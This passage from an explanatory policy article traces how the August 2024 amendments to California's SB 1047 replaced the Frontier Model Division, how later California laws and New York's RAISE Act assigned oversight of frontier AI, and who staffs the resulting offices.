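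That objection would apply even to a division staffed entirely by moderate engineers. But the letter also comes close to the warning about doomers. Anthropic wrote that many stakeholders "reasonably worry" about the division's wide latitude because, "depending on its opinions or political agenda", it might harm startups, independent developers or innovation in general. Anthropic didn't say whose agenda it meant. It could be that of safety advocates, or equally that of teachers' unions, whose pressure on the division Dean Ball had imagined. The concession is still notable because Anthropic predicted in the same letter that AI models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future.

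### What happened to each task

The committee passed the amendments on 15 August, ten days after the release of the podcast in which Wiener said he was not wedded to the division. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the CAIS Action Fund, explained the removal as a response to stakeholders "who worried about excessive institutional overhead". Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, TechCrunch).

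Neither man mentioned ideology. As supporters of the bill, they had no reason to repeat an accusation against their own side, so their statements don't rule out that somebody raised it in private. But cost and bureaucracy are enough to explain the removal. The Appropriations Committee reviews bills for their cost to the state, and it had just estimated that the division and the board would cost up to $10 million a year.

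The final text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), divides up the division's work like this:

| The division's task in July | After the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Updating the compute thresholds | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval |
| Safety guidance | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval; developers still only had to consider it |
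| Guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval; now binding rules for auditors |
| Receiving yearly certifications | Attorney General; now "statements of compliance", no longer under penalty of perjury |
| Receiving safety protocols and audit reports | Developers publish redacted copies; the Attorney General can demand the full ones |
| Receiving incident reports | Attorney General, still within 72 hours |
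| Obtaining customer records from computing clusters | Attorney General |
| Fees, emergency guidance, model jury instructions and advisory committees | No longer in the bill |

The auditing requirements became stricter. Developers would have needed a yearly audit from 2026 instead of 2028, and auditors who deliberately or recklessly broke the agency's rules could have been fined, up to a total of $10 million for related violations. The agency had until 1 January 2027 to issue those rules, so the first year's auditors would have had to rely on general best practice.

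The final bill also kept the power to change thresholds and left it stronger than Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic had suggested letting the Government Operations Agency raise the main threshold but not lower it, but legislators let the agency do both. They also loosened the standard slightly. The July text had aimed the thresholds at models posing "the greatest risk" of critical harm, while the final bill required only "significant risk".

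A new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning made this much less worrying for small companies. Anyone who spent less than that on computing to fine-tune a covered model was not a developer under the bill. No agency could change the minimum, which would have changed only with inflation, so the startup with the homework tutor would have been exempt whoever ran the agency. The agency could still change the number of operations. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 10^25 cost $10 million, so cutting the threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 would have brought in companies that spent between $10 million and $30 million. Cutting it further would have had no effect because of the $10 million minimum.

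Anthropic had asked for a higher minimum of 10 percent of the original model's cost whenever that came to more than $10 million. For a model that cost $1 billion, the minimum would have been $100 million.

The amendments also made Ball's scenario of an idle office that looks for problems to pursue less plausible. A developer that breached its safety duties now faced civil penalties only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Officials could therefore no longer pressure a company by threatening to fine it for a flaw in its paperwork.

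### Was the division "eliminated in name only"?

In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published in From the New World, Brian Chau wrote that legislators had just renamed the division the Board of Frontier Models, and that it "was eliminated in name only". He called the CAIS Action Fund's description of the change misleading and the bill "a microcosm of Doomer influence".

The August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division rather than renaming it, and the board above it had been in the bill since June. The amendments also eliminated the division's fees, its advisory committees and the prospect of a staff working only on advanced AI. Chau has a stronger case about the division's powers, because another agency took control of the thresholds and gained new authority over auditors.

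The board itself grew from five members to nine:

| Seat | Who would appoint |
|---|---|
| Member of the open-source community | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Member of the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in AI safety | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
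| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members with no required background | Senate Rules Committee |

For someone with Chau's worries, this board was arguably worse than the old one, because it reserved a seat for an AI safety expert. The Governor would have chosen five of the nine members, compared with three of five in July. In both versions, the Legislature's appointees needed only one of the Governor's to form a majority. If the Speaker and the Rules Committee had both chosen people convinced that AI threatens human survival, the AI safety expert could have given them that majority.

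That would have taken a good deal of coordination. An expert in AI safety doesn't necessarily expect human extinction, and the Governor could have dismissed the one on the board at any time, since members served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. The bill also required members to be free of outside influence and barred them from having a financial interest in anything the board regulated. The board had to approve the rules for auditors, so the ban would probably have covered a stake in an auditing firm. Brandon Gorrell had alleged a similar conflict of interest over Gray Swan.

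A majority on the board would also have had limited power. The Government Operations Agency would have written the regulations and guidance, and the board would have had to approve them before they took effect. The board could have held up a draft until the agency changed it, but could not have issued its own rules. If it had rejected new thresholds, the existing ones would have stayed in force. Safety advocates with a majority would still have needed the agency's cooperation to lower a threshold, and the Governor also appoints the agency's secretary.

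### Whom the amendments won over

In July, Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if legislators accepted all its amendments. They did not accept them all, but in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as roughly halfway between the original and its own proposal. It judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain of this.

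Some of Anthropic's remaining doubts were about what had replaced the division. The agency's safety guidance was not binding, but the agency also set the rules for compulsory audits, and the auditors had to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". Anthropic did not expect this combination to bring back unnecessary enforcement before any harm had occurred, but it worried that the wording was ambiguous. It was also uneasy that the Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm. And it urged the state not to "commandeer" the bill for unrelated goals, much the same danger Ball had described.

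Other critics changed their position less. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), who had written to Newsom against the bill four days earlier, thanked Wiener and the Assembly for the added flexibility but still found "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* said a16z "has loudly opposed" SB 1047, which could refer to the firm's campaign before the amendments. Chau also cited open letters from a16z and Y Combinator. These probably predate the amendments and so don't show what either firm thought of the division's removal.

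Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, six weeks after the division was removed from it. Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

### California after the veto

Newsom then convened a group of AI researchers and other experts, whose final report in June 2025 became the basis for SB 53, a narrower bill that Wiener also wrote. Newsom signed it later that year. The law did not create a Frontier Model Division or a board.

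SB 53 assigns the work to existing offices (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and large developers' confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General receives whistleblower reports and can sue for penalties of up to $1 million. An earlier draft also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

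The most telling difference is in who decides which companies the law covers. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators also removed that power. The Department of Technology, which would have housed the division under the spring 2024 version of SB 1047, now only has to recommend changes each year from 2027, and the Legislature can ignore them. The power that a16z had considered "unchecked" in the division's hands therefore went first to the Government Operations Agency, then to the Attorney General, and finally to no agency. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 after what it called careful consideration of the lessons from SB 1047.

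California has since moved some way back towards the 2024 design. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law on certifying independent organizations to review AI models for safety risks and on regulating AI auditors, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). That order, issued on 18 September, told the Government Operations Agency to speed up the state's new AI oversight laws (*Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). The same agency would have written the audit rules under SB 1047. The order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Five days later Newsom named outside experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). In early December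 he was planning another order to help agencies put new AI rules into effect faster, according to Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026).

### New York's dedicated office

New York later created an office of the kind that California had dropped. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services that reports to the department's superintendent (amendment published by the New York State Senate). Hochul had proposed the office in January 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT (Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026)).

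DIGIT has some powers that the Frontier Model Division lacked in July 2024. It can make rules to implement the law "as needed", while the California law gives no agency such broad authority, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Those rules could include new reporting or publication duties, and the office can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state's Attorney General can pursue larger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that.

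Developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million fund the office, each paying a proportionate share of its running costs. Ball's objection to the division's fees applies at least as well to these charges.

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026, barely three months before the law takes effect. Gilman is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches the subject at Fordham Law School (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). DIGIT opened registration for large developers on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to lead enforcement of the law, headed by Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division (StateScoop (2026), in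 *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*). The unit was still hiring at the time (EconoTimes (2026), in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

New York's first two known appointees were lawyers with backgrounds in compliance and economic justice. This is modest evidence against the idea that only safety advocates would want such jobs, but it reveals little about who will do the technical work, and California might have hired differently.

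Criticism of the RAISE Act has partly repeated a16z's 2024 complaint. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* to the "significant authority" that the law gives state agencies. An accusation that the office's staff want to slow AI down would be harder to use against them now because, as Spangler noted, executives of several major AI companies called for an industrywide slowdown in September 2026.

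The beliefs of DIGIT's staff could soon matter much more. At the end of October, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0, described in StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The bill would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training models and for automated AI research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, an authority the Frontier Model Division would not have had. It would also require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, wants those examiners to have "the same kind of technical background" as the companies' own researchers, so New York would be recruiting from the same small pool of specialists that California worried about in 2024.
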